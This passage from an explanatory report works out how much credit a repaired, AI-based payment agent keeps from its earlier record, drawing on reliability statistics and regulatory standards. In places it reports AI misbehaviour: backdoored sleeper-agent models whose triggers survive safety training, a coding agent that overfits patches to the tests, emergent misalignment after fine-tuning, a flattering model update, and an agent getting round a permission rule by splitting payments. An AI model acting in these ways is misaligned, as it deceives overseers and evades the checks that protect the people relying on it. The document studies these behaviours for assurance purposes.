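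The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, faces the same danger when it uses results from adults to judge a drug for children. Without a discount, the adult data could overwhelm the results of the trial in children. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, recommends reporting the effective sample size, which is the number of new patients who would provide as much information as the old evidence. It also lists what makes old data relevant, including how recent the data are and how similar the patients, treatment conditions and measurement methods are.

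Most of these factors have a counterpart for an automated system:

- **Age** matters mainly as a sign of other changes. Software doesn't wear out, but suppliers change their invoice formats and fraudsters learn new tricks. If nothing relevant has changed, a two-year-old payment is as informative as yesterday's.
- **Similarity of tasks** often calls for separate counts instead of a discount, since no single weight turns a record of mostly domestic invoices into good evidence about foreign ones.
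- **Similarity of version** depends on what the engineers changed. A corrected currency table leaves more of the old evidence intact than a new language model does.
- **The value at stake** may matter too. Jøsang and Ismail let feedback on expensive transactions carry more weight, so that trivial ones don't dominate a rating.

A company may be able to make a more specific judgment than a percentage. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes earlier work on systems that replace an older system or move to a new environment. In that work, the assessor states how confident they are that the system is no worse than before, then calculates what the old record supports given that confidence. Engineers can use evidence from the repair to argue about that judgment, but it's hard to know what evidence would show that w is 0.5.

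### Records earned under supervision

Supervision is the clearest reason to treat successes and failures differently. Suppose the clerk who checks payments notices only a fraction c of the errors. Each payment then looks correct with probability 1 − cp. The chance that s payments all look correct is

(1 − cp)^s ≈ (1 − p)^(cs)

So s apparently clean payments are worth only c × s perfectly checked payments. An error that the clerk noticed keeps its full weight. If the clerk notices half of the errors, this is exactly the rule that leaves the agent needing about 5,140 more payments, provided that someone checks the new payments properly.

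The arithmetic is different when a person approves each payment in advance and the log contains only the payments that went out. Suppose the agent errs on 1 payment in 100, ten times the company's limit, and the approver stops 95% of the errors. Over 3,000 payments the agent makes about 30 errors, but on average only 1.5 reach a supplier. The log would contain no more than one error about 56% of the time, so this agent would often have a record as good as the payment agent's despite being much worse.

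Here each success should have a weight equal to the share of errors the approver misses. If the approver misses 5%, the 3,000 approved payments count as about 150 unsupervised ones. The more errors the approver catches, the less the log shows about how the agent would work unsupervised, and with a perfect approver it would show nothing. Counting the approver's rejections and corrections as failures avoids this problem.

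Logging the rejections is not enough if people also influence which work reaches the system. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns about records from vehicles with human drivers, who avoid some dangerous situations before they develop. Those records may cover mostly low-risk conditions and omit situations that an autonomous vehicle would get into. Similarly, an experienced clerk may handle odd-looking invoices personally, so the agent has no results on those invoices to reweight.

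The quality of supervision can also change over the life of a record. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that supervising a vehicle can become harder as it improves, because people's ability to step in depends on how often it fails. A clerk who hasn't found an error in 2,000 payments may look less carefully at the next 1,000. A forgetting factor would then give the most weight to the latest part of a clean record, which could be the least reliable part.

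### Letting new results set the weight

An assessor can let the weight of the old results depend on how well the new ones agree with them, instead of fixing it. The FDA calls this dynamic discounting. It notes that these methods give the old results less weight when the two conflict, but require more choices, such as how to measure similarity and how quickly the weight should fall.

One option is to treat the weight on the earlier record as another unknown with its own prior, as in the normalized power prior that *From priors to performance* (2026) describes. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) explain in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that, as the earlier and new datasets grow, one would expect the weight to approach 0 if they conflict and 1 if they agree. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*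 that, for a broad class of models, the weight does go to 0 if there is any discrepancy, however small, but doesn't settle at 1 when the data are fully compatible. Reznik defends the first result because a tiny weight on a huge dataset can still amount to a useful number of observations, but he considers the second a real loss.

Another option is a mixture prior, which is easier to try on the payment agent. Suppose the company gives a 50% chance that the old record, including the error, applies in full, and a 50% chance that it is irrelevant, in which case the company uses the uniform prior. After only 100 correct payments, the chance that the old record applies rises to 99%. The agent then needs about 3,640 correct payments to regain its authority, almost exactly as many as if the company had counted the old record in full from the start.

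The 100 correct payments don't show that the repair was harmless, because an agent that errs on 1 payment in 500 would make no errors on them about 82% of the time. The weight rose because the uniform prior makes high error rates so likely that 100 correct payments would be very surprising. If the company replaces that alternative with a damaged agent that errs on 1 payment in 500, the same payments raise the chance that the repair was harmless from 50% to only 53%, and 1,000 correct payments raise it to about 81%. The weight therefore depends far more on the alternative the company chose than on what the agent has done so far.

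An adaptive weight can react too slowly when failures are rare. In one of Reznik's examples, a success rate moves from 30% to 50%, and each observation gives over 400 times as much information about that change as one payment gives about a halving of the agent's error rate. When outcomes vary that much, the weight can adjust within a small trial. The weight on the payment agent's earlier record may stay high until the agent, if damaged, has already made more wrong payments.

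### Fixing the weight in advance

The main objection to down-weighting is that people often choose the weight for convenience. After a failure, the owner can calculate how many payments each weight would require and then find reasons for the one that fits the schedule. A weight of 0.5 is especially suspicious because it sounds moderate and rarely comes with an argument.

Statisticians reply that an analyst can fix the weight before seeing the results. The FDA asks companies to specify and justify the whole method in advance, and suggests that settling the details before anyone knows the results of the earlier trials can help. It also asks for evidence that nobody selected only the favourable studies. Regulators accept old data under such conditions. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a product for preventing the recurrence of *C. difficile* infection, with support from an analysis that formally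 incorporated an earlier trial.

The owner of a payment agent will already know the agent's record when a failure occurs, so it should write the weights into its policy before the first one. The owner won't know what the repair will involve, but it can set one weight for configuration changes and another for a new model, and state whether failures keep their full weight. A company with several earlier versions could also use the variation between them to set the weights. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, give a formal way to derive a guide value from a model of how related datasets differ. Their method is little help at a first demotion, when there is only one earlier version.

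The company can also test how much its choice of weight matters. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recommends repeating the analysis with several fixed weights. But a cautious company can't simply require the agent to pass at every weight from 0 to 1, because the strictest weight would then decide the result. With an even discount for the payment agent, that weight is 0 under the confidence-bound requirement, which means a full restart, and 1 under the prediction requirement, which removes the discount.

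The test is useful only if the company can defend a narrower range. Weights between 0.25 and 0.75 leave the payment agent with 3,915 to 4,406 payments to go, a difference of about ten working days. The company should then repeat the calculation with the failure at full weight, which raises the upper figure to 5,888.

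## Crediting the record once the root cause is fixed

After a repair, an owner will often argue that the failure no longer matters. Suppose the payment agent's engineers trace the error on the 3,000th payment to one line of code, which treated a credit note in a foreign currency as an ordinary invoice. They correct that line and change nothing else, so the code that handled the other 2,999 payments is the same as before. The owner therefore wants to delete the failure from the record and keep the successes. The agent would then need 1,603 more correct payments to reach the original requirement of 4,602, which would take about 32 working days at 50 a day.

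### The argument for full credit

This rule is statistically sound if the repair removed the fault and did no damage elsewhere. The repaired agent would then have made the first 2,999 payments correctly too, so they count as a clean record for it. Unlike a weight of 0.5, the rule has a justification that an outsider can check.

Full credit becomes much riskier when an owner can claim it repeatedly. Suppose an agent errs on every 500th payment, and each time the engineers find and fix a plausible cause. After 4,611 payments, nine of them wrong, deleting the failures leaves a record of 4,602 correct payments, which is enough for the agent to get its authority. If the company counted the nine failures, the agent would need 18,778 payments in total. An improving agent should go longer and longer between errors, so errors at steady intervals suggest that the repairs are achieving little, a pattern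 that deleting the errors hides.

Even a single use of the rule can leave too little new evidence. An agent that failed on payment 4,602 would need only one more correct payment after its repair. The payment agent would need 1,603 more. But if the repair had damaged it so that it now erred on 1 payment in 1,000, it would still have about a 20% chance of completing all 1,603 without an error.

### Partial credit for a repair

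Engineers have an established way to give a repair some credit without deleting the failure. MIL-HDBK-189, the US military's handbook on reliability growth, covers systems that are tested, repaired and tested again. Reliability-growth methods use a fix effectiveness factor, d, the fraction of a failure mode's rate that a repair removes. A failure mode is one particular way of failing, such as misreading foreign credit notes. If the mode caused failures at rate r before the repair, it causes them at rate (1 − d) × r afterwards.

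Failure discounting applies the same idea to the record. It counts the old failure as 1 − d failures and keeps the successes at full weight. With d = 0.7, the payment agent's record becomes 0.3 failures in 3,000 payments. Under the gamma approximation used for down-weighting, the company then needs about 5,260 payments in total to be 99% confident that p is below 0.001. The agent has already made 3,000, so it needs to make about 2,260 more.

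| Fix effectiveness | The old failure counts as | Correct payments still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 failures | 1,603 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | about 1,830 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | about 2,260 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2,670 |
| 0 | 1 | 3,635 |

Each 0.1 on the factor counts for roughly 200 payments, or four working days. The engineers who made the repair are often best placed to estimate the factor, but they also have an interest in a high one. Checking their estimate against new payments is slow. If the fault caused an error on 1 payment in 3,000 and the repair did nothing, there would still be about a 59% chance that the fault caused no errors in the next 1,603 payments.

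A factor of 0.7 is also ambiguous. It can mean that the repair removed 70% of the failure mode, or that the engineers are 70% sure it removed all of it. For the payment agent, the two readings give similar answers, about 2,260 and 2,310 payments. But no factor between 0 and 1 can represent a repair that made the agent worse.

### How much one fault contributes

Deleting the failure makes sense only if it was mainly evidence about the fault that the engineers removed. Consider two agents that each err on 1 payment in 2,000:

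- The first has 100 faults, each of which causes an error on 1 payment in 200,000. Fixing one of them improves the error rate from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2,020.
- The second has one large fault that causes an error on 1 payment in 2,500, and small ones that together account for 1 in 10,000. Fixing the large fault leaves an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Either agent could make 2,999 correct payments and one error, and in either case the engineers could find the fault behind the error and fix it properly. But the first agent's error was also a sign of the 99 other faults that remain, so the company should keep counting it after the fix.

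Real faults differ greatly in how often they cause problems. In the IBM data mentioned earlier, from Adams (1984), *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, many faults would each cause a problem only about once every 5,000 years on one installation. The most frequent faults would each cause one about every year and a half, but only about 2% of the faults belonged to the two most frequent classes. A fault that an engineer finds by reading the code is therefore likely to be one that rarely causes a problem.

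A fault that has already caused a failure is different, because frequent faults tend to show up first. This favours credit, and people who cite Adams against credit can miss it. The engineers can also estimate how often the fault caused errors. If 1 in 1,500 of the company's payments involves a foreign credit note, and the old agent gets half of those wrong when the engineers rerun them, the fault accounted for about 1 error in 3,000 payments. This estimate is a much better basis for credit than the single error in the log.

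### Repairs that fail or do harm

Yin and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, found that 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for post-release bugs in four large operating systems were wrong and affected users. Operating systems are unusually complicated, so the share may be lower for a small payment program, but a company would need a good reason to assume it is close to zero.

Some wrong fixes leave the original fault in place but make the system no worse. How much the old record still counts therefore depends on how often a repair lowers reliability overall. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say that this frequency should limit an assessor's confidence in a repair, and that it should come from similar circumstances, including the complexity of the system and the process for approving changes.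 A company can estimate it from a history of its own repairs, but without one it has little to go on except the engineers' opinion.

Software agents now write some repairs, and a rate for human programmers may not apply to them. A coding agent that keeps revising a patch until a set of tests passes can produce code that handles only those tests and fails on slightly different invoices. The company should therefore hold some tests back until the patch is final. This also helps with human programmers, but it matters more with an agent that can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon.

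### When the fault is in a trained model

A root cause is harder to define when the error comes from a language model. The way the model handles foreign credit notes depends on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers usually can't tell which ones caused a particular mistake. They can train the model further on corrected examples until it gets them right, but whatever produced the error may still be there.

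Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated an extreme version of this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the misbehaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to find in tests. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary retraining fails, but it does mean that good behaviour on the corrected examples is weak evidence that the cause is gone.

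Retraining also weakens the other half of the argument for credit. When engineers correct one line of a conventional program, they can often show that domestic invoices never reach that line, but further training can change how a model responds to any input, including the domestic invoices it used to handle correctly.

The case for keeping credit is stronger when the fix is an outside check. Suppose the engineers leave the model alone and add a small program that holds any payment whose amount doesn't match the invoice. Salako and colleagues argue that if a new version adds an independent safety monitor to the old one, it can fail unsafely only on demands where the old one did, so it should be at least as safe, whatever the old failure probability was. This applies only to unsafe failures. The check could still hold payments that the agent should have sent, so the company would need new evidence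 about delays.

### What doubt about the repair costs

Safety standards give little guidance on how much credit to give the earlier record. Salako and colleagues explain that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts earlier use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, and they suggest this is too strict. Other guidelines let earlier operation count after a change, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that they don't specify how much.

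In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from an assessor's confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. The change between the two can be a bug fix. In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p, exactly.

There is then a probability c that the new system is no worse, and in the worst case its failure probability is exactly p. There is also a probability 1 − c that it is worse, possibly so much worse that it fails on every demand. The expected failure probability of the new system is therefore at most

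c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

Suppose the old agent was known to err on 1 payment in 10,000, and the company is 99% sure that the repair left it no worse. In the worst case, where a bad repair makes the agent err on every payment, the expected error rate is about 1 in 99. It would be 1 in 100 even if the old agent had been perfect, so the 1% of doubt about the repair makes the old agent's quality almost irrelevant.

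This figure is very pessimistic, because the first payment would expose an agent that gets every payment wrong. A short run of correct payments therefore improves it a great deal. In the same example, ten correct payments after the repair reduce the worst case to about 1 in 2,200, and 100 reduce it to about 1 in 7,300. The worst case is then an agent just reliable enough to have made those payments correctly.

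Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who doesn't know the old system's failure probability and is only 99% sure that it was at most 0.1%. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability starts at about 11%. It falls to about 0.5% after ten clean demands and 0.104% after 1,000, but never below 0.1%, however long the clean run continues. This is because both of the assessor's beliefs would still be true if the new system's failure probability were exactly 0.1%.

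The assessor can get below that floor by giving some probability to the old system being much better than 0.001. In another of their examples, the assessor has the same beliefs but also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system had no faults at all. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst case is then about 1 in 27,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The assessor can't make this same assumption about a demoted system, because its failure showed that the old version had a fault.

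The remaining difficulty is choosing c. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified this kind of confidence in practice. For bug fixes they suggest a cautious 0.5, reasoning that programmers are trying to improve the software and succeed more often than they make it worse. Such a low value makes the old record hard to use. Even 90% confidence can require a longer test than ignoring the old system would. In one of their examples, supporting an expected failure probability of about 1 in 8,800 takes 100,000 clean demands, while the classical calculation reaches the same figure as a 99% bound after about 40,000. An expected value and a bound aren't strictly comparable, but the example suggests that more background evidence doesn't always shorten the test.

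### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose the company is certain that the repair made the agent no worse. It might then use its distribution for the old agent's p as the prior for the repaired agent, and update it with new payments. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can be too optimistic, even though it gives the repair no credit for any improvement.

An invented example shows why. Before the repair, the company thinks the agent errs on either 1 payment in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and considers the two equally likely. The repair would leave the lower error rate unchanged and reduce the higher one to 1 in 500. The repaired agent then makes 300 correct payments.

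If the company uses the old distribution, it assumes that a bad agent has an error rate of 1 in 100 and would complete such a run only about 5% of the time. It therefore concludes that the agent is very unlikely to be bad, and the expected error rate drops to about 1 in 1,740. But after the repair, even a bad agent would err on only 1 payment in 500 and would complete the run about 55% of the time, so testing takes longer to expose it. The company should still take that possibility seriously, and the correct expected error rate is about 1 in 1,270.

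The relative gap widens as clean demands accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 clean demands, using the old distribution as the prior gives about 1 in 12,000, while the worst case is about 1 in 7,200. After 100,000, the figures are about 1 in 112,000 and 1 in 38,000. The company can safely assume that the repaired agent starts out no better than the old one, but not that it will earn trust at the same speed.

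### When a longer record helps

Whether a longer clean record for the old system raises confidence in the repaired one depends on exactly what the assessor believes about the change. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) contrasts two beliefs that are easy to confuse.

The weaker belief is about kinds of system. An assessor may know that systems built with a newer method are at least as safe as those built with an older method in 90% of comparisons. If an older system then proves exceptionally good, this suggests that its comparison may belong to the other 10%. In an example the paper takes from the 2021 work by Salako and colleagues, confidence in the new system rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without a failure, then starts to fall. It falls because the worst case is an excellent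 old system whose replacement just misses its target, and each further success makes it more likely that the old system is excellent.

The stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement, is about the particular change. The assessor is confident that the new version is no worse whatever the true failure probability of the old one. An added safety monitor can justify this, and so can a repair aimed at a known weakness if analysis shows that it works. Under this belief, each clean demand on the old system helps, but only up to a limit. With an endless clean record for the old system, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the new one meets its target is

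c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n]

Here n is the number of clean demands since the change, L is the highest acceptable failure probability, and g is a stricter engineering goal that the assessor thinks each version has a good chance of meeting. When n is zero, the expression equals c. The old record, however long, can't make the company more confident in the repaired agent than it is in the repair.

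For the payment agent, L is 0.001. If the engineering goal is 1 error in 10,000, the formula gives the following numbers for 99% confidence.

| Confidence that the repair did no harm | Correct payments needed after the repair |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 1,834 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 80% | 3,564 |
| 50% | 5,103 |

The 1,603 payments that full credit would require are enough only if the company is about 96% sure that the repair did no harm. Even that is generous, because the formula assumes an unlimited clean record, while the payment agent has 2,999 correct payments and one error. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention the case in the first row, where a regulator could in theory skip new testing if confidence in the change was already as high as the confidence required. At 50%, the cautious value for bug fixes, the agent would need more payments than after a full restart, though the comparison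 is slightly unfair because the restart figure uses the more favorable uniform prior.

Correcting one line of code may justify the stronger belief. Retraining a language model is closer to replacing the system with another of the same kind, so it justifies only the weaker one. A long and excellent record before the retraining might even be a reason to expect the new model to be worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old record should count in a related case, where the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In its example, an automated vehicle has driven through a city in winter, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. The target is a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per traffic scenario. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor's worst-case confidence that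 the vehicle meets the target is 84.4% without any winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 120 more summer ones would, which gives each a weight of about 0.12. A much longer winter record would add little. The paper leaves software changes for future work, so its numbers are only a rough guide to how much credit a repaired system might get.

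Some owners will also want to claim that the fault was the last one. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo note that many development practices aim at software with no faults, while safety requirements are usually probabilities, and that people rarely connect the two. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024), a follow-up to the 2022 paper, combines confidence that a design is free of faults, evidence from operation before the change, and confidence that the change did no harm. It finds that the earlier operation can add substantial trust, especially when the system has run little since the change, but again only up to a limit. How much it adds depends partly on the strength of the analysis behind the change. An engineer might reasonably claim that a short currency converter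 is free of faults after its one bug is fixed, but nobody could claim that for a language model.

### Evidence that earns the credit

The owner's case for credit should begin with a reproduced failure. If the engineers can't make the old agent repeat its mistake, they can't show that the repaired one has stopped making it. To reproduce the failure, they need a log like the one Salako and Muhammad describe for automated vehicles, which stores the software version and the full input with every decision. For an agent built on a language model, the log would also have to include the prompt, the agent's memory and the responses of any tools it used.

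Once the engineers have the original input, they can rerun it to measure the effect of the repair. Suppose the old agent gets the foreign credit note wrong in 40% of reruns. If the repaired agent handles it correctly 459 times in a row, the company can be 99% confident that the error rate on that input is below 1%, a reduction of at least 97.5%. The test might take an hour. It doesn't cover other credit notes, so the engineers should also vary the supplier, currency and amount.

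Engineers should also test the suspected cause by putting the fault back into the repaired agent. If the errors return, they have probably found the cause. If the errors don't return, something else changed between the two versions, perhaps a tool or a model update, and that change might later be reversed without anyone connecting it to the payments. Engineers can run a similar test on a language model by removing the new instruction or training data, although the result is less precise because retraining alters so much at once.

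The next step is to search for sibling faults. The programmer who overlooked the minus sign on foreign credit notes may have made the same mistake with refunds, or copied the faulty line into another part of the program. Finding several siblings lets the engineers fix them too, but it weakens the case for deleting the failure, because the agent then looks more like the one with 100 small faults. In that case the company should keep the failure in the record even after the known siblings are fixed. A thorough search that finds nothing supports a higher fix effectiveness factor.

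Regression tests are meant to catch damage to unrelated work, which none of this would reveal. The company still has the first 2,999 invoices and knows the right answer to each, so it can run them through the repaired agent without sending any money. If the repair had raised the agent's error rate to 1 in 500, the replay would expose at least one error about 99.8% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, it would do so about 95% of the time. These figures assume that the old invoices still resemble current ones and that nobody used them to develop the repair. If the engineers retrained the agent on them, a perfect replay may show only that the model memorised the answers.

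## When a repaired system counts as the same system

An operating record describes a system's work under one configuration of code, model, prompt, tools, settings and stored memory. A repair changes at least one of these. Before the company counts any of the payment agent's first 3,000 payments, it has to decide whether to treat the repaired agent as the one that made them.

A system whose code hasn't changed may still not count as the same system if its environment has. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which tracks a rocket's position and motion. The platform had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path, and the reused software failed within a minute of the first launch in 1996. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where people wrongly believed a new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

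Some existing rules about changed systems determine whether the owner needs a new approval, while others determine whether evidence from before the change still counts. These are easy to confuse, but a change can be too small to require a new approval and still make the old record misleading.

### Modified software in aircraft

Most software in airliners follows DO-178C, an industry standard that sets objectives for specifying, writing and testing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard as a way to show that software is fit for an aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains what a manufacturer should do with software approved under earlier editions. It describes one acceptable method and isn't a regulation. EASA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using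 EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart, matches the FAA document as far as practicable.

If the old software is good enough for the new use without modification, the original approval can stand. If it needs changes, the manufacturer must do a change impact analysis to establish how much of the software is changing, what else the changes could affect, and how to verify the result. Engineers then do that verification and report the results to the regulator. They retest the parts the change could have affected, so they don't have to classify the whole system as "same" or "different".

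The manufacturer must also review the software's history before reusing it. If safety-related problems occurred in service, it must plan how to resolve them, and it must correct any related weaknesses in its development process before modifying or reusing the software.

This approval depends mainly on how developers built and tested the software, and little on hours of successful flying. But DO-178C allows product service history as an alternative source of evidence. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, quote the previous edition, DO-178B, which defines this history as "a contiguous period of time" in a known environment, during which "successive failures are recorded". The period has to be continuous and include its failures, so an owner can't cut the bad week out of the history.

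*Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) compares the rules in several aviation standards. Under DO-178C, the owner must identify every configuration change made during the service period and investigate whether it affected the relevance of the earlier history. Under DO-278A, the stricter equivalent for ground-based air traffic systems, uncontrolled changes to the running code may invalidate the history, and the owner must consider whether a failure invalidates all experience from before it was corrected.

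A companion document to DO-178C states that a system's history may remain valid after a repair if the owner shows that the safety problem had no systemic cause. The owner cannot use the history if the development process was inadequate and the correction could introduce new defects. Possible signs of a weak process include errors that return after a repair, which may indicate poor version control, and partly fixed problems, which may indicate poor regression testing. The payment agent's history might remain valid if the fault was one programmer's slip with a minus sign, but it would be harder to defend if nobody had tested negative amounts anywhere in the program.

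The record is also not evidence about parts of the software that were not in use. Suppose the payment agent could open new supplier accounts, but the company switched that feature off for the probation. The 3,000 payments are then no evidence about the feature. If the company switches it on as part of the repair, it can't keep relying on the record.

Manufacturers rarely rely on service history. Ferrell and Ferrell attribute this to the difficulty of showing that the history is relevant and sufficient, and to the lack of consistent guidance. DO-178C later added the length of the history to the acceptance criteria but specified no required length, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012). Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing guidance into decision diagrams and found that most paths through them ended in discarding the history. Their work was research for the FAA, not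 FAA policy, but it suggests that applying these criteria honestly often leads to something close to a full restart.

### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, the electronic safety standard, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, both have a route called "proven in use" that lets an owner argue from experience instead of from the development process.

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from an advisory annex to IEC 61508 that shows how much experience is enough. For the second of the four safety levels, a system that acts on demand needs 4,600 demands without a failure for 99% confidence. This matches the payment agent's original probation because both use the same formula and the same target of 1 failure in 1,000.

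The formula assumes that the software never changes, and *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, criticises the annex for this. In its example, a system that works continuously needs nearly 500,000 hours without a failure to reach even the lowest level. The software must stay exactly the same throughout, in addition to the usual conditions that the inputs are representative and every failure is noticed. A company that runs 100 copies and updates them every month would collect only about 73,000 hours on each version, so it could never reach the target without combining versions.

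(The chapter describes the result as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. It is really 99% confidence that failures occur less than once per 100,000 hours on average. A system exactly at that limit would get through 100,000 hours only 37% of the time, and 99% confidence in a clean run of that length would take almost 10 million hours.)

The chapter firmly rejects the idea that an owner could accept slightly different software in return for slightly less confidence. Software has many points where a tiny difference in the input leads to completely different behaviour, so a small change in conditions doesn't guarantee a small change in results. This is a good argument against a routine discount, but it doesn't rule out credit where engineers can trace what a particular change affects.

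ISO 26262 is more flexible and accepts a product whose design and conditions of use are identical or very similar to those of an earlier product. But for the most critical functions it requires about 1.2 billion hours of operation without a relevant incident. That figure corresponds to only 70% confidence, which the payment agent would have reached after 1,204 clean payments.

Daniels and Tudor distrust this use of statistics altogether, but their rule is probably the most practical. If anyone changes the software, the count restarts from zero unless the owner can justify why the change doesn't invalidate the earlier data. They note that stress tests on airframes follow the same approach.

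### Legal tests for changed products

In the United States, a maker can often bring a new medical device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. French railway law similarly requires changes to a system to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Littlewood and colleagues describe both as examples of claims that a new system is no worse than the old one, and note that nobody appeared to have defined such claims formally.

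These tests compare a repaired agent with the old one, which can be a poor baseline when the old one was demoted. An agent at least as good as the demoted one may not be good enough, because the failure lowered the company's opinion of the old agent. US law partly recognises this problem. A device that the FDA has removed from the market can't serve as a predicate, although a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify one. A company should therefore compare the repaired agent with the original requirement, and use equivalence to the old agent only to decide how much of the record carries over.

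Under other rules, a regulator approves certain changes in advance. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the agency has applied this to devices that use AI. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they will affect the device's benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

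The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. If such a system undergoes a "substantial modification", it will need a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

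UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects any system covered by the vehicle's official approval. Some of the software in these systems carries an identification number, which the manufacturer must change if an update requires an extended or new approval. An inspector can use the number to identify which approved software should be in the vehicle.

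None of these rules specifies how much of an operating record still counts after a change. Their main lesson for the payment agent is to plan for repairs before any failure, which matches the advice to set a weight in advance. The company could list the repairs it expects to need, such as a lower payment limit or a corrected currency table, and the tests each would require.

### Why effects are easier to trace in code than in a model

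By recording the path an input takes through a conventional program, engineers can often show that it never reaches the line they changed. They also have to check for indirect effects, such as whether the new line alters data that another part reads later or slows the program down. This can be laborious, but it often produces a defensible list of what the change could and could not affect.

A language model generates text by converting its input to numbers and repeatedly combining them with its weights, the numbers set during training. A typical model uses most of its weights for every input, so it has no separate section for foreign credit notes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, adjusts many of the weights slightly. Some methods train only a small set of added weights, often less than 1% of the total, but the model still uses these for domestic invoices as well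 as foreign ones.

A small adjustment to the weights can also have a large effect on the output. If the model was almost equally likely to choose "pay" or "hold", a tiny shift can reverse the choice. An agent bases its next step on that choice, so one different word can lead to a different sequence of actions. Engineers can measure how far the weights moved, but they can't predict from that distance which payments will change.

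In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a security class. The researchers used deliberately bad examples and chose the questions, so the 20% figure does not estimate the risk from an ordinary repair. But the training changed behaviour that nobody reading the data would have expected it to affect.

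Routine updates can also change behaviour that nobody is testing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in standard evaluations and user trials, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI later said that its pre-release evaluations had not specifically measured flattery. Regression tests can reveal damage only in the behaviour they check, and this limit matters more when engineers can't narrow down where the damage might be.

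### Four repairs to the payment agent

Suppose the payment agent is built on a language model, and the company can respond to the error on the 3,000th payment in one of four ways.

| Repair | Earlier evidence that plausibly survives | What tests have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A permission rule outside the model | Nearly all of it, including the failure | The rule catches the error in general, and the agent doesn't find a way around it |
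| A changed tool or prompt | For a tool, payments that never used it; for a prompt, much less | Payments that should be unaffected come out as before |
| Fine-tuning | Evidence about the tools and the work, and weak evidence about the agent | No new errors on fresh invoices of every kind, or in behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| A new base model | Evidence about the tools and the work | Everything the original probation had to show |

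The **permission rule** is the outside check described earlier, which holds any payment whose amount doesn't match the invoice. The company can run the rule over all 3,000 logged payments and see exactly which ones it would have held. The company should be wary of giving the rule credit for catching the known error, because anyone can write a rule that blocks a payment they already know was wrong. The rule should also catch similar errors that its authors haven't seen.

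The log can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might try again with a different amount or split the payment in two. Testers therefore need to trigger the rule on purpose many times, watch what the agent does next, and check every other way money could leave the account.

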